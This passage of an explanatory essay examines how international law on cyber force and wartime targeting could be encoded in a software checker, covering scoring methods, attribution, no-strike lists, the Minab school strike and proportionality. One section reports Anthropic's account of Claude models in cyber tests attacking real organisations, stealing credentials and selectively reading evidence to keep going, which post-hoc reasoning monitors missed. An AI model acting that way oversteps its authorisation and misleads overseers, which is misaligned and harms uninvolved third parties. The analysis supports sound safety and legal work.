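|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.15 | 8 | 8 |
| Immediacy | 0.12 | 8 | 9 |
| Directness | 0.08 | 8 | 9 |
| Invasiveness | 0.16 | 9 | 5 |
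| Measurability | 0.09 | 8 | 9 |
| Presumptive legality | 0.12 | 8 | 5 |
| State involvement | 0.12 | 5 | 5 |
| Military character | 0.16 | 8 | 4 |
| **Weighted total** | 1.00 | **7.80** | **6.45** |

The totals then go on a scale with a low band, a central grey area and a high band. The gas attack falls in the high band and counts as a use of force, while the code attack falls near the top of the grey area.

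A weighted average is a poor model of this area of law. Schmitt calls severity the most significant factor, but here it weighs less than invasiveness. Physical harm is also supposed to be enough on its own, which no single factor can be in an average. A slow, well-hidden sabotage of a water supply might kill hundreds of people and score 10 for severity but 3 for every other factor, giving a total of 4.05, far below that of either Metro attack.

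Pipyros and colleagues identify a different weakness. Only states can breach the UN Charter's ban on force, so an attack with no state behind it should fail the test completely. But if the gas attack scored zero for state involvement, its total would still be 7.20, in the grey area. They therefore try multiplying the factors together, with the weights as exponents:

`score = severity^0.15 × immediacy^0.12 × … × military character^0.16`

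The original scores now give 7.71 for gas and 6.14 for code. A zero for any factor makes the total zero, which fixes the problem with state involvement but creates others. For example, an attack with no military character would score zero even if it killed thousands of people.

The final method combines the two approaches. It averages severity, immediacy, directness and invasiveness, then multiplies the average by measurability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 1 or 0 for each of state involvement, military character and presumptive legality. Gas scores 7.48 and code scores 0, which looks much clearer.

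That clarity depends on two unexplained changes to the inputs. Both attacks originally scored 5 for state involvement, but now the gas attack scores 1 and the code attack 0, although terrorists carried out both. The order of the measurability scores has also been reversed, from 8 for gas and 9 for code to 0.9 for gas and 0.8 for code. With the original order, the scores before the yes-or-no factors would be 6.65 for gas and 6.72 for code, putting the code attack slightly ahead and the gas attack in the grey area.

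Pipyros and colleagues offer their method as an aid to interpretation where lawyers disagree. They say they did not intend to provide an "absolute algorithm" that gives the right answer for any input.

### Changing the weights

The choice of weights can determine the result, even when the arithmetic is done carefully. Suppose a foreign state halts payments between A's banks for two days and nobody is hurt. The scores and weights below are invented, and a total of 6 or more counts as a use of force.

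| Factor | Score | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Immediacy | 9 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Directness | 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Invasiveness | 8 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Measurability | 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Presumptive legality | 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| State involvement | 7 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Military character | 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **Weighted total** | | **6.35** | **5.80** |

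The second set of weights moves a tenth of the total from immediacy and invasiveness to military character, and the operation no longer counts as a use of force. A lawyer could defend either set. The United States treats every use of force as an armed attack, and on that view A could claim a right to respond with force only under the first set.

A defender of scoring could reply that lawyers already weigh these factors but don't write the weights down. Two officers who rely on instinct may reach different conclusions about the same facts, and neither may be able to say why. With a fixed scale, both get the same answer, and critics can see which number to challenge. The changed inputs in the Metro example support this reply, since anyone can find them by comparing the published tables.

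This is a good argument for using scores to organise a discussion, but consistent answers can still be wrong. As with disputed readings of the law, a checker could calculate the total under every set of weights that A's lawyers consider reasonable, and escalate to a person when the results differ. It would then escalate the attack on the banks, and probably many of the other difficult cases.

Wingfield, Michael and Wijesekera, who had earlier scored the Metro attacks, proposed a similar division of labour in *Optimizing Lawful Responses to Cyber Intrusions* (2005). They described two linked decision trees. A computer would run one at high speed, using only criteria it could verify objectively. Lawyers would work through the other, which would contain the grey areas. At each decision they would have the relevant legal sources at four levels of detail, from a citation to the full document.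 The software would record every question and answer and assemble the chosen sources into a draft legal brief. This was only a proposal, and it depended on volunteers from law schools to build and maintain the trees.

### An automatic counter-strike

The computer's tree would be most useful where people are too slow. Margulies (2020) writes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* that seconds can separate an effective response from devastating damage. Suppose A is at peace and malware is deleting files at an American port. The traffic comes from a computer in State C. A's defensive agent could disable that computer within two seconds (an invented figure).

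Under the peacetime chart, the agent has no clear right to strike back. Nobody has been hurt, so this is probably not an armed attack. The plea of necessity can apply even against an unknown attacker, but only if striking back is the only means of protection, and the port can disconnect its own network instead. The remaining option is a countermeasure against C, which requires C to be responsible.

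The computer's address does not establish that. Experts traced the Estonian attacks to Russia and at least 177 other countries. Somebody may have hijacked the machine in C or rented it, as A's agent does in the server case. An automatic counter-strike by B to defend its fuel server would then hit C, which had done nothing.

Finding the real attacker can take much longer than two seconds. Waxman quotes William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, as saying in 2010 that the forensic work might take months, if it succeeded at all. Even a public claim of responsibility may not establish who the attacker was. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) describes attacks on banks claimed by a group called the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters. Researchers disagreed about whether the group had carried them out, and Senator Joe Lieberman blamed Iran.

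A mistake about which state is responsible can also make a countermeasure unlawful. When a state acts in self-defence against an armed attack, it has to identify the attacker reasonably but not necessarily correctly. For countermeasures, most of the manual's experts thought that a state acts at its own risk. Suppose A's agent names the responsible state correctly 95% of the time (another invented figure). About five of every 100 counter-strikes would then hit a state that was not responsible, and each of those could be an unlawful act by A, however good the evidence had looked.

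The same 95% confidence might be enough for a missile strike in response to an armed attack. Schmitt explains the difference by the severe consequences of failing to act against an armed attack. A checker's confidence threshold for attribution therefore has to depend on which legal basis A is relying on, and for countermeasures no threshold below certainty removes the legal risk.

The agent could instead treat C as responsible for failing to stop the attack, but this would not be quick either. C has to know about the operation before it can be at fault, so A would normally have to tell C and give it time to act. If C tried and failed, it would have met its duty, and A could not take countermeasures against it.

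Margulies would give states some leeway in judging how large a response may be, provided they take precautions. These include mapping an adversary's networks in advance, using a second system to monitor the agent, and helping to repair any unintended damage. Margulies accepts that a duty to take such precautions in peacetime is partly a proposal for what the law should become. The leeway concerns the size of the response, so it would not excuse a strike on the wrong state. Mapping networks beforehand might help with attribution, but it would require A to intrude into many networks that never attack it.

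Even a correct attribution would not make the counter-strike safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* warns that cyber counter-attacks may harm third parties and be difficult to contain. The computer in C might belong to a clinic, for example, and two seconds may not be enough time to check.

A checker could still allow some responses at machine speed. The agent could block the traffic, isolate the infected machines and save the evidence, all on the port's own network and with the port's permission. None of this requires A to know who the attacker is. Wingfield and colleagues propose a compatible default of starting with the most restrictive set of legal rules and moving to another only as evidence about the attacker comes in. Here that means treating the incident as a crime until somebody shows otherwise.

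### The server in the wartime flowchart

In the main case, A and B are already at war and A knows whose server it wants to wipe, so attribution isn't a problem. The wartime chart has a different set of steps:

| Step | Test | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Type of conflict | Hostilities between states make it international | Settled for an open war, less clear if the hostilities are only cyber |
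| Neutral territory | Whether the neutral state is failing in its duties, how seriously, and whether it will act | Agreed in outline, with no measure of "serious" |
| Weapon | Whether it can be aimed at a military objective and its effects limited | Largely settled |
| Attack | Damage, injury or death | Settled for physical harm, disputed for lost function or data |
| Target | A military objective or a person who may be attacked | Settled for most equipment, disputed for data |
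| Tactics | Not indiscriminate or perfidious | Settled wording that depends on what is feasible |
| Precautions | Everything feasible to spare civilians | No measure of "feasible" |
| Proportionality | Civilian harm that is not excessive | No measure of "excessive" |

The type of conflict is easy, since A and B are both states and are openly at war.

The next step is a problem because the chart has separate branches for operations in enemy territory and in neutral territory, and the wipe involves both. On the neutral branch, A's lawyer has to decide whether C has breached its neutrality. It hasn't, so the result is "stop". But that branch is meant for cases where B is misusing C's territory and A wants to respond there. The chart has no step for deciding whether A may use a computer in C.

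Schmitt writes in the accompanying text that a belligerent may not take remote control of a neutral country's computers and launch attacks from them. This ban clearly covers hacked machines, but A rented this one. A's lawyers would have to choose a rule for rented machines before a programmer could complete this step.

The weapon check depends on whether A has reviewed the wiping tool and whether the tool stays on the server. Malware that spreads uncontrollably may be acceptable on a closed military network, but this server also runs hospital software. An agent might also write or modify its tool during the operation. Schmitt notes that the duty to review a cyber weapon still applies when a unit develops it in the field, although a legal officer's evaluation for the commander can be enough. A checker could compare the tool with a record of the approved version, but a changed tool would need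 a new evaluation.

The manual's experts were divided over whether an operation is an attack if it forces the victim to reload the operating system, or if it deletes data that a system needs for its intended purpose. A full wipe does both. Foreseeable injury to patients would make the wipe an attack, as it would under the Israeli and French definitions, but someone would have to judge how much the hospital depends on the software.

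If the wipe isn't an attack, the chart lets A proceed unless the operation affects something with special protection, such as medical activities. The chart has no test for whether software on a shared army machine has that protection.

Deciding whether the server is a military objective is simpler. Schmitt writes that any military use, however slight, turns a civilian object into a military objective, so the army's fuel schedule is enough to make the server one. Treating the blood records as a separate object could change this answer, but most of the experts thought that data isn't an object.

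The step on tactics may stop the full wipe. One of Schmitt's examples of an indiscriminate attack is striking a dual-use system when it would be feasible to strike only its military part. If the agent can delete the fuel schedule and leave the blood software alone, the full wipe fails at this step, before anyone considers proportionality. The chart does not define "feasible". To use invented figures, separating the files might take the agent another hour and double its chance of detection, and A's lawyers would have to decide whether that was too much.

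The chart gives precautions as an instruction, "take precautions in attack", with no question and no route to "stop". A person can follow that instruction, but a program needs a list of things to check, such as whether the agent looked for other users of the server and compared less harmful options. Schmitt's text, unlike the chart, says that an attacker must cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate, so an encoder would have to add a route to "stop". The attacker must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. Here, a warning to the hospital could tip off B's army, so somebody would have to weigh the risk to patients against the loss of surprise.

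For proportionality, Schmitt specifies some of what to count. Damage includes the lost function of civilian systems and foreseeable harm to people whose treatment the attack disrupts, such as a patient injured by a delayed transfusion. It excludes mere inconvenience, such as an hour of irritation for hospital clerks. However, "excessive" has no definition. Most of the experts rejected the suggestion that extensive harm is always excessive, since a large enough military advantage can outweigh it. A fixed upper limit on civilian harm would therefore be stricter than the law as they understood it, though a government could impose one in its rules of engagement.

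If the wipe passes every step, the final box lets A proceed "consistent with any special protections". The hospital's special protection must therefore still be checked after the last test, and a program that treated the box as *allow* would skip that check.

Deleting only the fuel schedule would avoid most of these difficulties, but it would still require deciding whether A has the right to use the computer in C, because that right does not depend on what A deletes in B.

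## Where would the facts come from?

Schmitt's wartime chart, like any encoding of the law, takes the facts as given. If A's agent wrongly reports that only B's army uses the server, even a flawless rulebook can't reveal the mistake. It may clear the full wipe, and the hospital would then lose its blood records.

For the server, the checker needs at least five facts:

| Fact | Where it could come from | How it could be wrong |
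|---|---|---|
| Who owns and uses the machine | Registration records, intercepted traffic, accounts on the machine | The registered owner may be a reseller, and a hosting company can quickly give the same address to a new customer |
| What else it supports | Running programs, files, connections to other machines | A program that runs once a week may be idle when the agent looks |
| What fails if it stops | Hospital procedures, past outages, intelligence on blood stocks | It is mostly a forecast of how people will cope |
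| How far the code can spread | Tests on a copy, a map of connected machines | The copy may differ from the real network, and the map ages with each new connection |
| Whether backups exist | Backup logs, connections to storage | A log can show that a copy exists, but not that anyone can restore it in time |

The agent could find out much of the first two from inside the server. The others depend partly on facts that a scan of the disk would not reveal, such as whether the blood bank has a printed list, or whether the only technician who can restore the backup will be on holiday.

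Searching for longer also increases the risk that B will notice the intrusion. The checker therefore needs a record of what the agent looked for as well as what it found, because "no civilian use found" is weak evidence if the agent searched only briefly.

The military facts can be out of date too. B's army may have moved its fuel planning to another system last month and left the old schedule on the server. Wiping the schedule would then gain A nothing, and the server might no longer be a military objective.

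### No-strike lists and damage estimates

Armed forces already keep some facts in a form that software can read. A no-strike list records hospitals, schools, places of worship and other objects that the law or the rules of engagement protect. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff set out how to keep one in the instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, whose 2009 version is public.

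Comparing a target's coordinates with such a list is about the easiest check a machine could make, but people have failed to make it. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. US Central Command's investigation found that the hospital was on the no-strike list. The crew had taken off without the list, and their headquarters had it but did not notice that the coordinates matched, which software would have detected.

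But a list protects only the things on it. It also identifies them mainly by location, which works badly for computers. A's list may include the hospital in B but not the server in another town that runs the hospital's blood software. The hospital could also move that software to a different machine overnight. A useful list for cyber operations would have to record services and the machines they depend on, and someone would have to keep it current.

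The same instruction explains how to estimate collateral damage, the military term for incidental harm. Staff first identify the target and check what surrounds it. They draw a circle around the aim point, with a radius based on data about the weapon's effects, and look for civilian objects inside. If there are none, they can stop. Otherwise they see whether a different warhead, fuse or angle of attack would reduce the danger, and consider how well nearby buildings would withstand the blast. If civilians are still at risk, they estimate casualties, in simplified form, like this:

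`casualties = floor area affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor`

The number of people comes from tables that vary with the type of building and the time of day. Suppose a blast would affect 1,000 square metres of offices that hold three people per 100 square metres by day, and the casualty factor is 0.25 (all these figures are invented). The estimate is 7.5 casualties by day and none at night, if the offices are empty. When an estimate exceeds the limit in the rules of engagement, a more senior commander decides.

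The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the method is not an exact science. It leaves out passersby, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions. It also relies on staff having identified the target correctly, so if they mistake a school for a barracks, they will not count the children inside as civilians.

### Why blast estimates don't work for networks

A radius is useful because blast weakens with distance. An attack on a network can harm people who depend on it, however far away they are, so wiping the server might hurt nobody in the next room and endanger patients 80 kilometres away. Engineers can also measure a bomb's effects through repeated tests of the same type on a range, whereas every network is different and keeps changing. A bomb does most of its damage at once, but the harm from a lost service grows with time and depends on how people respond.

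In June 2024, criminals used ransomware to disable the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals could no longer match blood to patients at the usual speed, so they used more type O blood, which is safe for most patients. The health service then appealed for type O donors across England. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. A year later, one of them confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. Even with a complete map of Synnovis's network, the attackers could not have predicted the shortage without also knowing what doctors do when they cannot match blood.

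The US *Law of War Manual* requires commanders to consider some effects of this kind. In its example, an attack on a power plant cuts electricity to a connected hospital, causing deaths soon afterwards. An attacker has to count those deaths, but not more remote harm. A's checker would therefore have to forecast what happens to the hospital's patients, and the published estimation method has nothing like the radius or the population table for making that forecast.

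A programmer could start with a record of which services depend on which, and how long each can manage without the others. Suppose the hospital can work from paper for 12 hours. If restoring the software takes 8 hours, patients may be safe, but if it takes 30, they are at risk for the last 18. A would have trouble finding the real figures, but even a rough range would be more useful than a blast radius, because it would show that A most needs to know the restoration time.

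### A red cross for servers

B could spare A some of this guesswork by marking its medical systems. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem for this purpose with ETH Zurich, and showed a prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026. *Red Cross plans digital emblem to protect humanitarian services from cyberattacks* (Taştan Sevinç, 2026) describes it as a cryptographic signature that certifies systems belonging to the Red Cross and Red Crescent or to military and civilian health services. Several national Red Cross societies have tested it.

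Software can verify a signature almost instantly, so the emblem would suit a checker well. Like the red cross on an ambulance, it would not physically stop an attack. Philippe Stoll, who works on the project, says in Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?* that the aim is to prevent attackers from saying "I didn't know".

The technical standards are at an early stage. IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* sets out the plan of a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards. The group must finish three documents in strict order, covering the requirements, the general architecture, and a protocol for finding and validating emblems through the domain name system, which translates domain names into internet addresses. The group had planned a last call for comments on the requirements in November 2025. In July 2026, the requirements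 document was still a draft and was the only document the group had adopted, according to the IETF. The proposed format for the emblem itself was still an individual submission.

An international conference of states and Red Cross organisations encouraged the ICRC's work on the digital emblem in 2024, and the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) reports that the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, selected the project as an outstanding case in November. But no treaty yet recognises the emblem. States could add it to the technical annex of Additional Protocol I through a streamlined amendment process, but the United States is not a party to the Protocol.

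Even a finished emblem would not solve the server case, because under the existing rules the parties to a conflict may mark only things with exclusively medical functions, and B's army also uses this server. To use the emblem, the hospital would have to move its blood software to a separate machine, which would protect the software better even without the emblem.

The emblem also only makes existing legal protection visible, so a checker should treat a valid emblem as a reason to stop but should not assume that a system without one is unprotected. B's army could misuse an emblem, because a signature can prove who vouched for a machine but not what the machine does.

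### An old record at Minab

The UN fact-finding mission's findings, from September 2026, are the fullest official findings published on the school strike at Minab. The mission concluded that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It classified the strike as an indiscriminate attack, though its report is not binding.

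In mid-October, advisers to Hegseth planned to hold back the Pentagon's own report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The public has therefore learned about its findings only from officials who spoke anonymously.

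They blame a series of smaller errors, starting with the outdated record. Commercial satellite images suggest the walls separating the school from the base had stood since 2017. The old classification was still entered into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day.

People then reviewed the site in several stages. But as Semafor pointed out, reviewers who had outdated information and didn't compare new satellite photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Repeated approvals add no evidence if they all rely on the same record.

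Less is certain about AI's role. US officials have said publicly that Maven helped identify targets in the campaign. The anonymous officials claim that Maven processed the Minab record and that some staff relied on it too heavily. Nobody has publicly shown that an AI model caused the misclassification, which was years old. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame. It also reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

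Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly shown staff warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the later account, in which staff expected Maven to flag outdated information and apparently took the lack of a flag as reassurance. The warnings may have been in another system, or different people may have seen them. The later account suggests that a check on the age of the evidence was missing, while CNN's suggests that the check existed but people could skip it.

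Such a check is easy to program. The checker could be set not to return *allow* if the newest evidence of how a site is used is more than, say, 90 days old. The hard part is dealing with the sites that fail. Suppose 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets had failed, and re-examining each took half an hour (invented figures). That is 150 hours of work. The Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Ten people could have finished in 15 hours, but one person would have needed more than six days of nonstop work. With a deadline set in advance, commanders would have had to drop targets, find more staff or switch off the check.

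### Tests that reached real systems

An agent can also get a false fact from its instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described everything as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

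One model, Claude Opus 4.7, got the target's ownership wrong. The fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and it was reachable over the network. When Anthropic replayed parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with the attack much less often.

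Claude Mythos 5 misjudged how far its code would spread. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, intending the fictional company to install it. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. The model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems.

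The false instructions only partly explain what happened. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models' reasoning described the internet as simulated. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing. Mythos 5 took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Separate copies of the model that Anthropic showed the same outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

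Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A checker would have the same weakness if it accepted the agent's statement that only B's army uses the server. It should instead receive the evidence itself, such as the connection logs and the list of files. A second program that has not seen the agent's plan could then interpret that evidence, much as the separate copies did in Anthropic's experiment.

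The checker should also not treat A's orders as evidence. An order can show that a commander authorised an attack on a military server, but not that the targeted server is the one the commander meant.

### What to do with doubt

Additional Protocol I requires a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt, but it gives no percentage that a programmer could use as a threshold, and states have not agreed how much doubt is enough. When Britain joined the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption for people applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment.

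A percentage also doesn't show where the doubt comes from. Two sites could both score 95%, one from yesterday's photographs and the other from a record that nobody has checked for ten years. Human Rights Watch warns that the person using an AI system's inferences may be unable to see that they are unreliable. The source of the doubt matters legally because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. If one new photograph would settle the question, A should normally get it, whatever the score. But if B is about to move its launchers and no further check is possible, the same score might be enough for a reasonable commander to act.

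A threshold can also mislead when several facts must all be right. If each of the five facts about the server has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%. Errors also add up across targets. If 1,000 targets each have a 95% chance of being military, about 50 of them are probably not. A commander might accept a 5% risk for one urgent target but not 50 mistaken attacks in a day.

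The presumption also covers only an object's status, so A can't use it to decide whether to assume that the hospital has a backup. The legal test for that is what harm a reasonable attacker would expect from the information available. Assuming there is no backup would be a cautious design choice. Servers have no single normal use, so the checker could instead apply the presumption to each program on the disk. It would then cover blood-supply software, which is normally civilian, but not an army's fuel schedule.

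For each fact, a better design would record its probability, the supporting evidence, the age of that evidence, and what the agent did to look for evidence against the fact. Several reports based on the same photograph would count as one source. If there were still doubt about whether a normally civilian object was being used for military purposes, the checker would return *deny* until new evidence arrived.

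For other unknowns, the checker could test whether the answer would change the verdict. It is worth looking for a backup if the full wipe would be disproportionate without one but acceptable with one. But if deleting the fuel schedule alone is acceptable either way, the agent need not spend another hour inside the server looking for a backup.

Escalating a question to an officer helps only if the officer can find out more or has a judgement to make. An officer given only the software's old record would have to guess, so the checker should suggest where to look. For example, if the question is whether B's army still uses this fuel schedule, the checker could suggest recent intercepts, which might show lorries leaving at the scheduled times.

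## Why does judgement on context resist encoding?

Suppose A's agent has established every fact about the server, including the state of the hospital's backup and B's fuel stocks. The checker would still have to decide whether the expected harm to patients was excessive and whether A had taken every feasible precaution. Some lawyers think software cannot do this. Akkus (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, concludes that present technology cannot turn IHL's vaguely defined terms into code. Assaad and Dorsey write that building proportionality safeguards into a system's architecture is "arguably" not technically possible.

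Four separate arguments can support the view that judgement on context resists encoding. No list of conditions foresees every case. Words such as "feasible" leave the decision to whoever applies them. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. The law may also require an accountable person to make the judgement, however good the software is. Better software might address only some of these problems, so the arguments need separate tests.

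### No list foresees every case

H.L.A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, argued in a 1957 lecture at Harvard that a general word has a core of clear applications and a fringe of doubtful ones. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart calls this feature open texture and explains why better drafting cannot remove it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and they haven't decided what they want to happen in cases they haven't imagined. The people who banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet, but until a child arrives with an electric toy car, nobody has chosen between the quiet and the child's pleasure. An encoder can fix the meaning of "vehicle" by listing the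 features that make something a vehicle. Hart accepts that this brings certainty, but says it also means "blindly prejudging" cases that nobody has seen yet. The ethical governor prejudged a case in this way when it treated a cemetery as cultural property.

Lawyers have tried lists in IHL too. In 1956 the ICRC drew up a list of military objectives that included airfields, stores of army fuel, and telephone and telegraph exchanges of fundamental military importance. Experts were to review it at least every ten years. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reproduced the list in its 2000 report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. Additional Protocol I instead uses a two-part test, which can also apply to things nobody could have listed in 1956, such as servers.

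A rule's requirements can also change while its wording stays the same. At a 2016 expert meeting on proportionality, whose discussions the ICRC published, one participant recalled the power cuts of the 1990–91 Gulf War. Their effect on civilians was not fully foreseeable at the time, but attackers in later wars could no longer call it hypothetical. By the same reasoning, the 2024 attack on Synnovis makes it harder for A to call a blood shortage unforeseeable. Someone who encoded the rule in 2023 might have had no reason to mention blood stocks.

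One reply is that a checker need only decide clear cases and can escalate the rest. Hart supports this up to a point, because general words would be useless unless people agreed about most ordinary cases. The ICTY committee likewise thought everyone would agree that a munitions factory is a military objective and an unoccupied church is not. The school at Minab was also a clear case to anyone who knew it was a school.

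Escalating unclear cases works only if the checker can tell which cases are clear. The American legal scholar Lon Fuller, in his reply to Hart, asked about patriots who want to mount a military truck as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller aimed the example at the idea that ordinary meaning settles the core cases. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether the rule should exclude it. A program would find every condition of the rule satisfied and would not escalate the case.

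An encoded targeting rule could mistake an old tank on a plinth in a town square for a military target. The predicate `tank(x)` would be true, so a rule based on a list of enemy equipment would not protect the memorial. It would be protected under the treaty's test because it contributes nothing to military action.

A human clerk working from a fixed list would also get the tank wrong. Hart objects to settling cases in advance, so his objection would not apply to software that could judge a new case when it arose.

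### Standards leave the decision to someone

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule in the narrow sense, because its author has already decided how fast is too fast. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, which leaves that decision to the driver and, after an accident, to a court. Hart explains that lawmakers use standards where circumstances vary too much for a fixed rule. For example, stopping to look and listen for traffic is a minor delay, unless the driver is trying to get a man to hospital before he bleeds to death.

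Much of the law of targeting consists of standards. The ICTY committee said the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is high but not absolute. It thought commanders and aircrew must have some discretion over which resources to use and how.

People who know the same facts can apply a standard differently. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge in Serbia's Grdelica gorge as a passenger train crossed it. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit the train. At least ten people died. The committee that reviewed the attack for the prosecutor considered the bridge a lawful target and believed that nobody had deliberately targeted the train. Its members agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate, but they disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb.

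A state can replace parts of a standard with rules. Hart describes legislatures that require "safe systems" of work and let a specialist body define what is safe in each industry. Rules of engagement can similarly specify part of what "feasible" requires. The experts at the ICRC's meeting generally agreed that cyber operations call for expert advice. A could therefore forbid wiping any machine until an engineer has reported on what it supports, and software could check that the report exists.

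A rule that requires an engineer's report before an operation would block some lawful operations, such as an urgent one when no engineer is available. It would also allow some unlawful ones, because an engineer can write a careless report. Wording the rule better can reduce both kinds of error but not eliminate them.

### What a casualty threshold decides

Militaries have already turned part of this judgement into a number. US forces used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", which Adams (2017) describes as the maximum number of possible civilian casualties that one decision-maker could approve. A strike that would exceed it needed approval from someone more senior.

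The American practice of setting numerical limits on civilian casualties grew out of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, according to Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who headed the drone cell that found him. Gersten told Defense Daily that a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove who the four people around Omar were. US Central Command later held a conference to agree on limits in advance. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and, for most targets, zero during much of the Obama administration. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* quotes a military report that wrote the limit as an equation, "NCV = 0".

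These numbers determined who had to approve a strike. They did not determine whether it was lawful. Suppose the limit is five (an invented figure). A strike expected to kill eight civilians might be lawful if it destroyed a missile launcher that was about to fire, though it would need a more senior commander's approval. A strike expected to kill one civilian might be unlawful if all it destroyed was an empty army lorry. A checker should therefore use the number like this:

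```
if expected_casualties > limit:  escalate to a senior commander
otherwise:                       continue to the proportionality test
```

A programmer who wrote *allow* on the second line would turn a rule about approval into a rule about legality. People may have done something similar. Gersten said the numbers were meant partly for lawyers and "other second guessers", who could be told to stand down if a strike was within the limit.

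Escalation also helps only if the senior officer reviews the case afresh. The ICRC's experts thought senior commanders would have more experience, staff and distance from the stress of battle, and that subordinates would have to explain the expected advantage clearly. But Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a limit of 15, and said Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. Coalitions can also bypass escalation. The ICRC's report mentions missions that went to a coalition partner because its forces had no such limit.

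The Pentagon dropped the numerical limits in 2018, saying it had found them neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, disagreed, citing strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. If Woods is right, a limit can save lives and is worth including in a checker. But it is a poor measure of legality and doesn't supply the missing definition of "excessive".

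### Lives and advantage have no common unit

The ICTY committee gave two easy examples of proportionality. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers. It may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. Most cases are harder, the committee wrote, because the comparison is often between "unlike quantities and values".

The committee listed questions that remain open even after everyone accepts the principle of proportionality. What relative values should the attacker give to military advantage and civilian harm? Which effects count, and over what time and area? How much danger must a commander accept for his own troops to spare civilians? The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same answers. It suggested using the judgement of a "reasonable military commander", and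 expected such commanders to agree in many clear cases, though not in close ones.

Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both. People can still rank many pairs of such values, as in the refugee camp example. The ICRC's experts agreed, for instance, that civilian life counts for more than civilian property, so any commander would destroy 30 shops to spare ten people. They disagreed about whether damage to property could ever outweigh a single life.

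Software can store a partial ranking of this kind. According to the ICRC's experts, armed forces have for years used matrices that grade harm and advantage as low, medium or high. High harm for a low advantage immediately counts as excessive, and some other combinations go to a superior. A's lawyers might let a checker decide only the two clearest of the nine combinations, high harm for a low advantage and low harm for a high advantage, and escalate the other seven. That would stop the worst attacks but leave officers with most of the work, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as "high".

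A checker that stops only the worst attacks can also let unlawful ones through. The experts agreed that IHL forbids *excessive* harm, while the war crime requires *clearly* excessive harm, so an attack can violate IHL without meeting the test for the war crime. If the checker blocks only clear violations, the fact that it allows an attack doesn't show that the attack is lawful.

Even civilian harm has no agreed unit of measurement. Several of the experts held that "a life is a life", whoever the civilian is. Provost and Wijenayake argue in *Collateral kids* that harm to a child must count for more than harm to an adult. If B's hospital is a children's hospital, the same wipe could be lawful under one view and unlawful under the other.

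### Do the human experts agree?

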